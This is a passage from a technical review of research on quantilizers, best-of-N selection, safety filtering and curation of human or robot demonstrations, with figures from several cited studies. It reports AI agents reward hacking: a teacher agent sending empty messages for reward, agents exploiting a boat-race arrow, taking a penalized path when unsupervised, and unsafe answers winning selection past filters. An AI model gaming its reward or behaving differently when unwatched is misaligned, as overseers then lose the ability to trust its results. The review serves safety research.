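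The comparison also somewhat favours the pessimistic algorithm, because the authors picked the best β for it but held N fixed for best-of-N. When they tuned N as well, the two performed about equally. Many of the differences across all their tasks were not statistically significant. The authors suspect this is because answers in these tests are either right or wrong, and theory predicts that best-of-N does well in that case.

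### What the bound implies for curation

Huang and colleagues take the base as given and do not consider narrowing it, so what follows is an inference from their bound. Curation changes both C and m. If it turns them into C′ and m′, the limit on selection improves only when

m/m′ > C′/C,

that is, when the reward model's error falls by a larger factor than the coverage coefficient rises.

In one simple case this is the break-even condition again. Suppose the reward model scores every exploit 1 when its true value is 0, and scores everything else correctly. Then m equals the exploit rate ε, and with C = 1/g, C × m is ε/g, the number of exploits per legitimate success. For the novel task's values of C and m, the theorem implies that on some problem the loss is at least 0.036 with the broad base and 0.051 with the curated one. The novel task is easier than those worst cases, since the authority's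 quantilizer lost only 0.02 and 0.04 on it.

Whether curation helps depends first on what the operator wants. If the aim is to behave like the vetted panel, and the panel wrote a tenth of all recorded plans, C is at most 10 with the broad base and exactly 1 with the panel's own, so narrowing improves coverage. The reward model's error may well fall too, since its trainers can spend the whole labelling budget on the kind of answer experts give. If the operator wants behaviour the experts did not show, narrowing raises C, possibly without limit, and the error would have to fall by at least the same factor to compensate, which is more than tenfold on the novel task.

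The error does not always fall, either. A reward model trained on ordinary answers may score expert answers less accurately. If a filter deletes half of the base, all of it bad answers that the reward model had already scored correctly, the remaining mistakes carry twice the weight. In that case m doubles while C halves, so the limit does not change.

### The demonstrators and the model learned from them

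The bound applies to the distribution the system samples from, which in practice is usually a model trained on demonstrations. Vetting the demonstrators establishes facts about them, but how far those facts carry over to the model depends on how closeness between the two is defined.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P(a)/Q(a)) over actions drawn from P, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is large when actions that are common under P are rare under Q, and infinite if any action that is possible under P has zero probability under Q. Training a model to predict demonstrations keeps KL(people‖model) small, so the model assigns reasonable probability to what the people do, but it may still assign some probability to things they would never do.

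*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the asymmetry of KL divergence. Suppose people never take a certain action, and a model takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches them. KL(people‖model) is then only about 0.01, but an agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the people. So an agent can stay close to a model that imitates people closely and still take actions that no demonstrator ever took.

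More demonstrations reduce the gap between the expert and the clone in familiar situations. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that in problems with finitely many situations and actions, a bound on KL(expert‖clone) shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In that setting, the cloned policy takes an action with probability (n + 1)/(N + A), where n is the number of times the expert took that action in the situation, N is the number of visits to the situation, and A is the number of available actions.

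Suppose a situation has ten available actions, one of which is an exploit that nobody ever chose. By the formula, a clone trained on 90 demonstrations of the situation gives the exploit a probability of 1/100. If vetting leaves ten demonstrations, the probability rises to 1/20, and if it leaves none, to 1/10. A quantilizer with q = 5% could raise the probability from 1/100 to 20%, and from 1/20 or 1/10 to 100%. A neural network would generalise from similar situations, so its estimates might be better or worse than the formula's, but they would still be guesses where it has no examples.

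Cohen and colleagues prove a much stronger result about an idealized imitator. This imitator assigns some weight to every hypothesis about the demonstrator that a computer program can express, and more weight to shorter programs. An agent maximizes a utility function while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. Developers train language models in a similar way, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to raise a score) with a penalty for departing from a base model.

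The proof pairs each hypothesis about the demonstrator with a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, after which it predicts that the demonstrator will maximize the utility function. The twin's program is longer only by the bits needed to describe the event, the utility function and one further number. If that takes 20 bits, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Demonstrations before the event can't reduce this share, because both hypotheses make the same predictions about them. When the event occurs, the imitator must therefore assign the switch some probability, and the agent can adopt it by diverging from the imitator by those 20 bits (about 14 nats) once. It can then maximize the utility function without diverging further, however safe the demonstrators were.

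By the same measure, quantilizing once at q = 5% moves the distribution 3 nats from the base, which is too little to make a one-in-a-million possibility likely. Four such selections in a row move it 12 nats. The theorem therefore matters mainly for strict or repeated selection.

The number of demonstrations does not appear in the theorem's bound and matters only indirectly. With more experience, the simple events have already happened and the remaining novelties take longer to describe, which raises the penalty for the switch. Cohen and colleagues show that this protection grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Collecting far more data would therefore add very little safety in novel situations, and losing some at random would presumably reduce it little.

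Curation isn't random, though, so it can remove every example of a situation that is easy to describe, such as a class in which most pupils have just arrived from abroad. Examples of such classes in the broad data would have ruled out hypotheses in which teachers behave strangely there. Without those examples, the situation becomes a new event with a short description, which is where the theorem applies most strongly. The paper doesn't prove this point about curation, but it follows from how the proof works.

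To test whether something similar happens in practice, the authors trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, also simulated by Mixtral, and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Its total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to send empty messages, which led the student to send empty replies. These counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few messages, and staying silent after that added almost none. With the 10-nat limit, the agent managed to get empty replies only part of the time.

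GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the base model's transcripts to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The authors doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from people than from the model that imitates them. The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to move a model into a simple pattern that its demonstrators would hardly ever follow. It does not confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

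The proposed remedy is an imitator that takes each action with the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 30% and 70%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator takes the first action 30% of the time, takes the second 40% of the time, and asks for help the other 30%. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any action. An agent close to this imitator is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator, and never does anything the demonstrator would never do.

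This would restore the value of vetting but reduce coverage. Good actions also get the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns them, and the system mostly asks for help when hypotheses disagree. The chance of asking tends to zero over time, but fewer demonstrations would leave more disagreement and so, presumably, lead to more requests at the start. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such an imitator and could not test it.

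### Penalizing atypical answers

Another form of pessimism, which takes less compute, lowers the reward model's scores for atypical answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the algorithm of Huang and colleagues is too conservative because it penalizes every departure from the base alike, which blocks some better answers that are only slightly unusual. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error is larger on answers unlike those it was trained on, so the error measures how atypical an answer is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and return the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

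The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the same small reward model that did worst in the GSM8K table. On GSM8K, accuracy with ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. The same penalty, trained only on GSM8K, was then tested on two harder sets of problems. There the reward model was so poor that using the penalty alone, which selects the most typical answer, worked better than using the reward model at all. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with both and 22.1% with the penalty alone. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, accuracy was 10.1% with both and 11.9% with the penalty alone.

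Some of the gain on GSM8K comes from formatting. The prompt required the final number on a marked line, and many high-scoring answers lacked that line. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong and lacked the line, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

But the penalty measures how familiar an answer is, not whether it is correct. It lowers the score of a correct solution with an unusual method or layout, just as it lowers the score of an exploit. If the penalty's strength is 1 and the solution's prediction error is two units higher than a rival's, its score before the penalty must be more than two units higher for it to win. Average benchmark accuracy can rise even when the method discards many such solutions, as long as it discards more wrong ones.

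Combining this penalty with curation would probably make the loss worse. Whether an answer counts as typical depends on the answers used to train the small network. If those come only from a vetted panel, good answers from outside the panel look atypical even when the base still produces them. An exploit that is common in the training answers looks typical and escapes the penalty. Curation can remove common exploits if reviewers recognise them, but the penalty works best against rare exploits that no reviewer has seen.

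## Experiments that select from demonstrations or filtered answers and count exploits

The bounds do not determine how exploits score relative to good actions, or how faithfully a trained model copies the actions selected for it. Several small experiments provide evidence on both questions. Some select from human demonstrations of simple games, and others select from a model's answers after a safety filter has removed those it classifies as unsafe.

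### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey took three games from a standard collection and gave the learning agents a deliberately wrong reward, or proxy, in each. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must reach a finish line on the right-hand hill in as few time steps as possible, and the proxy is how far right the car is at each step. In Hopper, a one-legged robot must stay up and move forward, and the proxy is how far it leans forward on average. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, while the true score subtracts a penalty for the time the ball spends between two bumpers, where a player can keep it bouncing indefinitely by nudging the table.

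He cloned the quantilizers from the top-scoring demonstrations. He also trained an imitator on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learner on the proxy alone. The last two columns of the table give q times the number of demonstrations.

| Game | Human demonstrations | What the reinforcement learner did | Kept at q = 0.1 | Kept at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 90 | 9 |
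| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | 384 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | 38 | 4 |

The paper is inconsistent about which quantilizers he tested. The text gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but the results chart shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, and the discussion also cites q = 0.01.

In all three games, the reinforcement learner reached a high proxy score but a low true score, and the quantilizers had better true scores. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the plain imitator, while those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds for both only in Hopper.

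Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, although theory would have favored Video Pinball. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where the hidden part of the score can only be a penalty, so it is the only one where a quantilizer has a guarantee. In Hopper, people who leaned forward more also tended to perform better, so ranking by the proxy selected good demonstrations. The guarantee concerns the worst case, and in an ordinary case this correlation probably matters more.

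Scarce data may explain some of the disappointing results. At q = 0.01, the network had about nine demonstrations in Mountain Car and about four in Video Pinball. Hopper, the one clear success, had about 38. If Carey's figure of around four hours of play covers all the Hopper demonstrations, even 38 of average length last only about two and a half minutes in total. A clone trained on so few examples will often reach situations that none of them covers, and its actions there will be unreliable.

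The proxy scores suggest where this happened. In Mountain Car, the quantilizers' proxy scores rose as q fell, so the clones reproduced some of what set the selected demonstrations apart. Their lower true scores may be due only to a misleading proxy. In Video Pinball, the quantilizers' proxy scores showed no clear trend, although each cut in q selected demonstrations with higher proxy scores. Clones that copied these demonstrations well should also have scored higher, so poor copying is a likely explanation there. Cloning four, nine or 38 randomly chosen demonstrations and comparing the results could settle the matter, but the paper does not include this test.

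If scarcity is the cause, strict selection has a drawback that Taylor's bound leaves out, and curation makes it worse. A designer who keeps one demonstrator in ten and then clones the top 1% of what remains would have about four Hopper demonstrations instead of 38. The designer could instead clone everything the vetted people did and select among the clone's outputs, which uses all the vetted data but takes more computation.

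The experiment can't test the ε/q bound directly, because Carey reports average scores and not how often each agent used an exploit. The exploit rate in the Mountain Car base was probably close to zero, since the experimenter recorded all 901 demonstrations by playing the game himself. The base was in effect curated down to one demonstrator, and imitating it worked better than selecting from it.

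### A grid with one false reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, tested quantilizing without demonstrations. Their agent moves around a grid of 25 squares. One square is corrupt and shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. One, two or four other squares are goals with a true reward of 0.9, and the rest are worth 0.1. The agent wanders until it has visited every square, chooses at random among those that show at least a threshold reward, and stays there. The base distribution is therefore uniform over the squares.

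The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs, with the threshold at 0.8. The last column shows the reward an agent would get if it chose evenly among the goals and the corrupt square.

| Goal squares | Ordinary reinforcement learner | Quantilizer | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

With two or four goals, the quantilizer's result is roughly what one would expect from the ratio of good options to exploits. With one goal, it is far below that expectation, and the authors do not explain why. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 gave a result of 0.378 with one goal, although the same two squares meet both thresholds.

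Everitt and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simple class of problems. Suppose a fraction f of all states is corrupt, and high rewards are plentiful, in the sense that for any δ between 0 and 1 at least a fraction 1 − δ of states has a true reward of δ or more. An agent that picks at random among states showing at least δ then lands on a corrupt one with probability at most f/(1 − δ), so its average true reward is at least

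δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent keeps at least the top 3% of states and earns at least 0.94 out of 1. But the guarantee relies heavily on the assumption of plenty. A designer who lowers f by removing states might also remove many high-reward ones, and the formula would no longer apply.

What is randomized over also matters. In one of their examples, a single action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. Common methods that randomize over actions spend most of their time in the corrupt state, because so many actions lead there. A quantilizer that picks between the two states goes to each half the time. A base made of demonstrations raises the same difficulty if people know twenty versions of one trick and only one honest method. The exploit rate has to include all twenty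 versions, even if each is rare.

### Filtering answers and then taking the best

Operators who curate by checking outputs often also select among the answers that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a common version of this, in which the system draws N answers, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest score from a reward model. An exploit here is an unsafe answer that passes the filter.

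The filter lets some unsafe answers through, and contamination is their share of the answers that pass. The reward model may then score these unsafe answers higher than the safe ones, which makes the system more likely to return an unsafe answer than if it picked at random from the answers that passed. This increase is amplification in the sense used for quantilizers.

A two-answer example shows how far it can go. The base gives an unsafe answer with probability ε and a safe one otherwise, the filter passes both, and the reward model scores the unsafe answer slightly higher. Best-of-N then returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears among the N draws at all, which has probability

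1 − (1 − ε)^N.

If ε is 0.1%, the chance of drawing the rare error at least once is 0.1% for a single draw, 63% for 1,000 draws and 95% for 3,000. The error becomes likely after about 1/ε draws, which is the average number needed to draw it once. Drawing ten times as many answers therefore cancels a tenfold cut in ε, as with a smaller q.

Average accuracy is again a poor warning sign. In this example, the safety model and the reward model both have root-mean-square errors proportional to √ε, so the errors approach zero as the unsafe answer gets rarer.

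The example is extreme because the unsafe answer always outranks the safe one. In general, the result depends on whether safe or unsafe answers are more common at the top of the ranking. Let g(t) be the probability that one draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let ε(t) be the probability that it is unsafe, passes and scores above t. These are the good-enough mass and the exploit rate from the break-even condition, written as functions of the target t. Drawing more answers raises the winning score, so the result depends on ε(t)/g(t) at increasingly high t.

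Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of returning an unsafe answer tends to 100% if t can rise with N so that N × ε(t) grows without limit while N × g(t) shrinks to zero. Among very high scores, the operator would then expect to find many unsafe answers and no safe ones. As a practical check, they suggest estimating which of the two expected counts reaches about one first as N grows. If the unsafe count does, a larger search will probably make the system less safe.

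### A simulation with known errors

They first tested this in a simulation where they controlled every error. Of all candidate answers, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Unsafe answers therefore make up 2.5% of those that pass. Among the answers that pass, safe ones have a true value of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model adds random error to these values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

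With N = 1, the system returned an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time, close to the contamination rate. At N = 8,192, it did so 99.96% of the time, and the average true value of the returned answer fell from 0.786 to 0.200. Picking at random among the answers that passed the filter kept the unsafe rate near 2.5% for every N, so the change came from the ranking.

The tails of the two distributions explain the size of the effect. To score above 1.6, a safe answer has to be overrated by four standard deviations, but an unsafe one by only 1.4. Safe survivors outnumber unsafe ones by 39 to 1 overall, but above 1.6 unsafe survivors are about 65 times as common as safe ones. A batch of 8,192 candidates contains, on average, six to seven unsafe answers above 1.6 and 0.1 safe ones.

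A better filter would help less than one might expect. If it cut the unsafe survivors from 1% of candidates to 0.1% and changed nothing else, the same arithmetic gives a rate of about 0.3% at N = 1 and a little over 50% at N = 8,192. Someone who tested the filter only on single answers would conclude that the problem had nearly disappeared.

Wachi and colleagues also varied the standard deviation of the reward model's errors on unsafe answers. When it was 0.2, the same as for safe answers, the rate of unsafe selection fell to zero by N = 32. When it was 0.6, the rate was about 70% at N = 8,192. Large searches are therefore harmful only if the reward model overrates unsafe answers enough to rank them at the top. Otherwise, searching removes exploits that the filter missed.

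Pessimistic selection among the survivors kept the rate between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N when its caution parameter β was 1. The rate reached 15% at N = 8,192 when β was 0.02, a setting that comes close to always picking the highest-scoring survivor.

### The same test with language models

For a more realistic test, they used 714 prompts that a safe model should refuse and drew 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, and used a separate classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for harmful behaviour, to identify unsafe answers among those that passed. They then ranked the answers that passed with two reward models, Beaver and Skywork.

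| Reward model | Unsafe at N = 1 | Unsafe at N = 256 | Part where no safe answer survived | Part where an unsafe answer outranked a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns split the rate at N = 256 into its two causes, and their sums differ slightly from the totals because of rounding. With one candidate, all of the 9.1% comes from cases where the only survivor was unsafe. Drawing more candidates nearly removes this cause, because a safe answer then almost always survives as well. The rest of the rate depends on the ranking. Beaver chose the unsafe answer often enough to raise the total, while Skywork did so less often, which lowered it.

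A larger search made the system safer when Skywork ranked the answers, even though the candidates, filter and labels were the same as with Beaver. The theory therefore does not show that strict selection after filtering must make a system less safe. Even with Beaver, the rate of unsafe answers rose by a factor of only about 1.5, although best-of-256 can in principle raise a rare answer's probability 256-fold. Replacing Beaver with Skywork also halved the rate of unsafe answers at N = 256. Curation that halved the exploit rate might have done the same, but it would have risked some loss of coverage, which changing the reward model does not.

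Skywork's highest-scoring answers among 256 candidates were mostly safe, but this does not show that larger searches would be safe too. A search through thousands of candidates would find much rarer answers, and unsafe ones could score highest among them. An operator would have to check the selected answers again at the larger N.

Pessimistic selection also made results worse with Skywork, as it had with the largest reward model in the tests by Huang and colleagues. At N = 256 with Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest-scoring answer.

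The team repeated the Beaver test with ShieldGemma as the filter, set to pass about the same share of answers. The unsafe rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, a rise not much larger than the statistical uncertainty. At N = 256, an unsafe answer outranked every safe one in 35% of the cases where both safe and unsafe answers survived the filter. The published figures imply that both kinds survived in about 39% of the cases where any answer did. A perfect ranking would therefore have returned unsafe answers about 1% of the time, and the worst possible ranking about 40%.

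HarmBench's classifier makes mistakes, and Wachi and colleagues do not treat its labels as the truth. It may have counted some harmless answers as exploits and missed some real exploits. Wachi and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini to grade how helpful and safe the selected answers were. With Beaver, these grades fell as N rose, although the reward model's own scores went up.

As selection becomes stricter, the true reward can rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possible patterns: the reward can rise throughout, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

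Selection also reduced rule violations in a robot experiment. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely in 43.8% of trials and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. The experimenters then drew 75 candidates at a time under three kinds of simulated error and selected either the highest-scoring one or, in a softer method, a random one weighted toward higher scores.

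| Simulated error | Violations, highest score | Violations, softer selection | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, softer selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-responsive dynamics | 7.8% | 5.2% | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Over-responsive dynamics | 9.5% | 7.2% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Output noise | 9.8% | 8.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Softer selection did better on both measures, which gives some support to the quantilizer's idea of not requiring the top score. But the best degree of softness differed by kind of error, and very soft selection lost most of the gain. An operator needs a count of real violations to choose the degree of softness, and the proxy can't provide that count.

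### What a filter's accuracy says about contamination

An operator who can't label the survivors might try to estimate contamination from the filter's average error. Wachi and colleagues give a bound for this. The filter scores each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) and passes those that score at least b. Let e be the root-mean-square difference between this score and the truth, averaged over the base, and let p be the share of answers that pass. Then

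contamination ≤ e²/(b² × p).

An unsafe answer should score 0, so if it passes, the filter's squared error on it is at least b². If the average squared error over the base is at most e², unsafe answers that pass can make up at most e²/b² of the base. Renormalizing over all the answers that pass divides this limit by p, giving e²/(pb²).

In the simulation, the bound is 4.1%, while the true contamination is 2.5%. The bound gets looser as the filter passes fewer answers. With e at 0.1 and b at 0.95, contamination is at most 1.3% if 83% of answers pass, which is roughly the rate for Llama Guard in the experiment. The limit rises to 11% if 10% pass, and if 1% pass, the formula exceeds 100% and gives no useful limit. When few answers pass, contamination can be serious even if the average error is low, because most of that average comes from answers the filter rejected.

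This matters most where a filter rejects nearly everything, as it might on an unfamiliar task. Contamination may still be low, since a stricter filter can remove a larger share of the unsafe answers than of the safe ones. But the operator cannot infer that from the filter's overall accuracy and has to examine the answers that pass.

Any later selection draws from the simulation's survivors, 2.5% of which are unsafe. For a quantilizer with q = 5%, Taylor's bound limits the chance of an unsafe answer to 2.5%/0.05, or 50%. Wachi and colleagues prove a more general bound that uses only the coverage coefficient of the final choice relative to the survivors. It gives a looser limit of 71% here, so it is mainly useful for methods that don't cap how much they raise each answer's probability.

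### When training never meets the safe behaviour

Both the filter and the ranking work only if some of the answers are good. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied what happens when a model is rewarded for a proxy before it has ever produced the intended behaviour. They adapted small grid games into text for language models to play. Each game has an observed reward, which the model receives in training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wants.

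One game, Boat Race, has a circular track with arrow squares that give a reward when the agent enters them in the right direction. The agent is meant to complete laps, but it can exploit the reward by repeatedly stepping on and off one arrow. In another game, Absent Supervisor, a short path leads through a penalized square, and the observed reward omits the penalty when nobody is supervising.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each round, the method samples several attempts from the same starting point and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, so training repeatedly selects from the model's own behaviour. In Boat Race, the two larger models ended up stepping back and forth. Their observed reward levelled off at about 22 and their hidden reward ended near zero, while a model that completes laps can get a hidden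 reward of about 50.

Before training, the models did badly on both measures, without this kind of gap between them. Training raised the hidden reward, which began at about −23 for the 7-billion-parameter model in Boat Race, but it raised the observed reward much more. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one. Its runs on these two games stopped before training had fully settled, so the final gap might be different.

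The authors attribute the failure to exploration. The models were competent enough to find a nearby reward at once, and training reinforced that behaviour before they had tried anything better. According to the paper, they never sampled a policy of completing laps. In the break-even condition, g was effectively zero, so selection could strengthen only the exploit.

Several standard remedies failed, probably for the same reason. Crediting individual steps instead of whole attempts changed nothing, since no attempt contained the steps that deserved credit. A prompt encouraging the model to explore only delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor, and showing the model ten past moves instead of two did not help either. A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the exploits, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent. Random variation in single words rarely produces a different plan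 that the agent follows for twenty moves.

The observed reward does not seem to have been the main obstacle in Boat Race. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the game and earned an average observed reward of 24.1, slightly more than the smaller models earned from the exploit. If both behaviours had been sampled, selecting by observed reward would not have favoured the exploit. A few demonstrations of laps might therefore have been enough to change the outcome, but Çağatan and Zhao did not train on any.

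A designer who took those laps from the larger model would need to vet some of its other behaviour. In a game that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, the same model earned the best hidden reward of the four large models tested, because it walked straight into the square that can shut it down. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the square for an item to collect. A designer who vetted demonstrators by score would have kept this model as an example of good conduct. A clone trained on its moves might behave quite differently if the switch no longer looked like something to pick up.

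## Robot-learning experiments that keep only the best demonstrations

Robotics allows unusually direct tests of curation because an experimenter can delete some demonstrations, clone the rest with the same learning method, and count how often the new policy completes its task. Each run of a cloned policy is one draw from the base, so when the target is to complete the task, the success rate is roughly the good-enough mass g. These studies do not count exploits, so they show how curation changes g but not how it changes ε. An exploit that fooled the success check would be counted as a success and raise the measured rate.

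### Deleting clumsy demonstrations

People who steer a robot arm by remote control differ in skill. Under a beginner's control, the robot arm shakes, overshoots and pauses, even when it finishes the task. Two people may also act differently in the same situation, and a policy trained to imitate both by predicting the average of their actions may do something neither of them would.

In *Learning from the Best*, Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026) split a clone's average squared error into the clone's distance from the average demonstrated action and the demonstrators' variation around that average, which no learner can reduce without different data. Deleting erratic demonstrations lowers the variation but leaves fewer examples, which makes the average harder to learn.

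The method ranks demonstrations by smoothness, because research on human movement links smoothness to skill. Its spectral score measures high-frequency jitter in the arm's speed. Its path score measures how far the arm strays from a smooth curve, with allowance for moments of contact. The method assumes that a success check has already removed failed demonstrations. The table gives success rates for policies cloned from the smoothest demonstrations and for policies cloned from all demonstrations.

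| Task and demonstrators | Kept | All data | Path score | Spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut on a peg, mixed skill | 50 of 300 | 76% | 75% | 72% |
| Square nut on a peg, better operators | 50 of 100 | 78% | 82% | 82% |
| Tool Hang, proficient | 100 of 200 | 63% | 58% | 71% |
| Transport with two arms, mixed skill | 50 of 300 | 39% | 46% | 55% |
| Transport with two arms, better operators | 25 of 50 | 42% | 36% | 54% |
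| Push Block, real robot | 100 of 200 | 68% | 88% | 84% |
| Pick and Place, real robot | 40 of 80 | 76% | 76% | 68% |

The largest gain in simulation was 16 percentage points, on Transport, with a sixth of the data. But the better score differs from task to task, and an operator has to pick one before seeing these results. The wrong score can lower success, as the path score did on Tool Hang.

For Push Block, Kulkarni and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 100 demonstrations, which averaged 59%. Deleting half the data therefore lowered performance by itself, but using the ranking to choose which demonstrations to keep more than made up for the loss. Each real-robot figure comes from only 25 trials, so the gap between 88% and 68% is 22 successes against 17, which could be due to chance. The trials varied the starting arrangement, but the paper reports no tests on new objects or scenes.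 Kulkarni and colleagues note that filtering helps only if the remaining demonstrations still cover the situations the task requires.

The gain depends heavily on who gave the demonstrations. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) used a related score, the total spectral power of the arm's position over time, to choose which half of each dataset to delete. Average success over eight tests rose from 58% to 74%. It rose from 25% to 55% on demonstrations from 15 non-experts, but only from 90.5% to 93.5% on a standard benchmark dataset.

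They also asked five older adults to demonstrate opening a microwave, and used each person's 15 to 20 demonstrations to fine-tune π0.5, a general-purpose robot model. Fine-tuning on only the best 60% of the demonstrations raised average success on the same task from 15% to 38%. All five models improved, though one went only from two successes in 20 to three.

Filtering by this score may work partly because it removes slow demonstrations. By Parseval's theorem, power summed over all frequencies is proportional to the sum of the signal's squared values, so the score as defined tends to grow with a demonstration's length, however smooth the movement. Someone who slips and tries again usually takes longer, so the filter probably removes many examples of recovering from a mistake.

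Deleting the wrong half of the demonstrations can make a policy less successful. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes CUPID, a method that traces a policy's successes and failures back to the demonstrations that influenced them. When Sojib and colleagues tested CUPID as a competing way to rank demonstrations, average success was 53%, compared with 58% without curation.

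A smooth demonstration may still use a method that the robot can't copy. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) introduces Demo-SCORE, which uses a trained policy's own attempts to choose which demonstrations to keep. It trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it at several stages of training, and trains a small classifier to tell the situations in successful runs from those in failed ones. It then deletes the demonstrations that look more like failures and trains again on the rest.

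Although every original demonstration had succeeded, removing some of them raised the average success rate on a simulated peg task from 79.9% to 94.4%, across several mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations. Keeping every demonstration and adding the robot's own successful runs raised it to 88.2%. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, filtering raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points, with 30 trials per policy. When the robot had to pick up a strawberry, most of the deleted demonstrations approached it from above. These looked fine to people, but the trained policy copied them unreliably.

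Chen and colleagues tested on the demonstrated tasks and warn that their filter may shrink the range of states the policy can handle. They recommend it for a final stage of training rather than pretraining, where wider data may help. The filter also depends on the success check. If people had demonstrated an exploit that passed the check, the filter would tend to keep it, especially if the robot could copy it reliably.

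### Defects that quality scores miss

Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, planted defects in demonstrations to test which curation scores would detect them. The demonstrations came from a simple simulator in which an arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. Bedi spoiled 40% of them, curated the full set with each of seven scores, and trained clones on 150 demonstrations from each curated set.

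Some scores worked well for filtering out demonstrations that had shaking or detours or stopped too early. A clone trained on the set with these flaws succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained only on clean demonstrations. Filtering with a score based on unusual action statistics raised success to 71%, although results varied widely between training runs.

In a second version, the gripper opened halfway and dropped the object. The table shows how often each score ranked a clean demonstration above a spoiled one (50% is chance) and how well the resulting clone performed.

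| Training data | Clean ranked above spoiled | Success of the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | – | 36.0% |
| Clean demonstrations only | – | 62.7% |
| Best by similarity to nearest neighbours | 86% | 48.0% |
| Best by agreement with the average path | 76% | 37.3% |
| Best by unusual action statistics | 54% | 35.3% |
| Best by smoothness | 24% | 27.3% |

The smoothness score here is spectral arc length, which Kulkarni and colleagues also used. It usually rated the spoiled demonstrations above the clean ones, and the clone trained on its selections did worse than one trained on all the demonstrations, although with three training runs per score that drop could be chance. Scoring demonstrations by their agreement with the average path caught most of the defects but barely improved the clone, perhaps because it also discarded useful clean demonstrations. Bedi concludes that the only reliable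 way to judge a curation method is by how well the trained policy performs.

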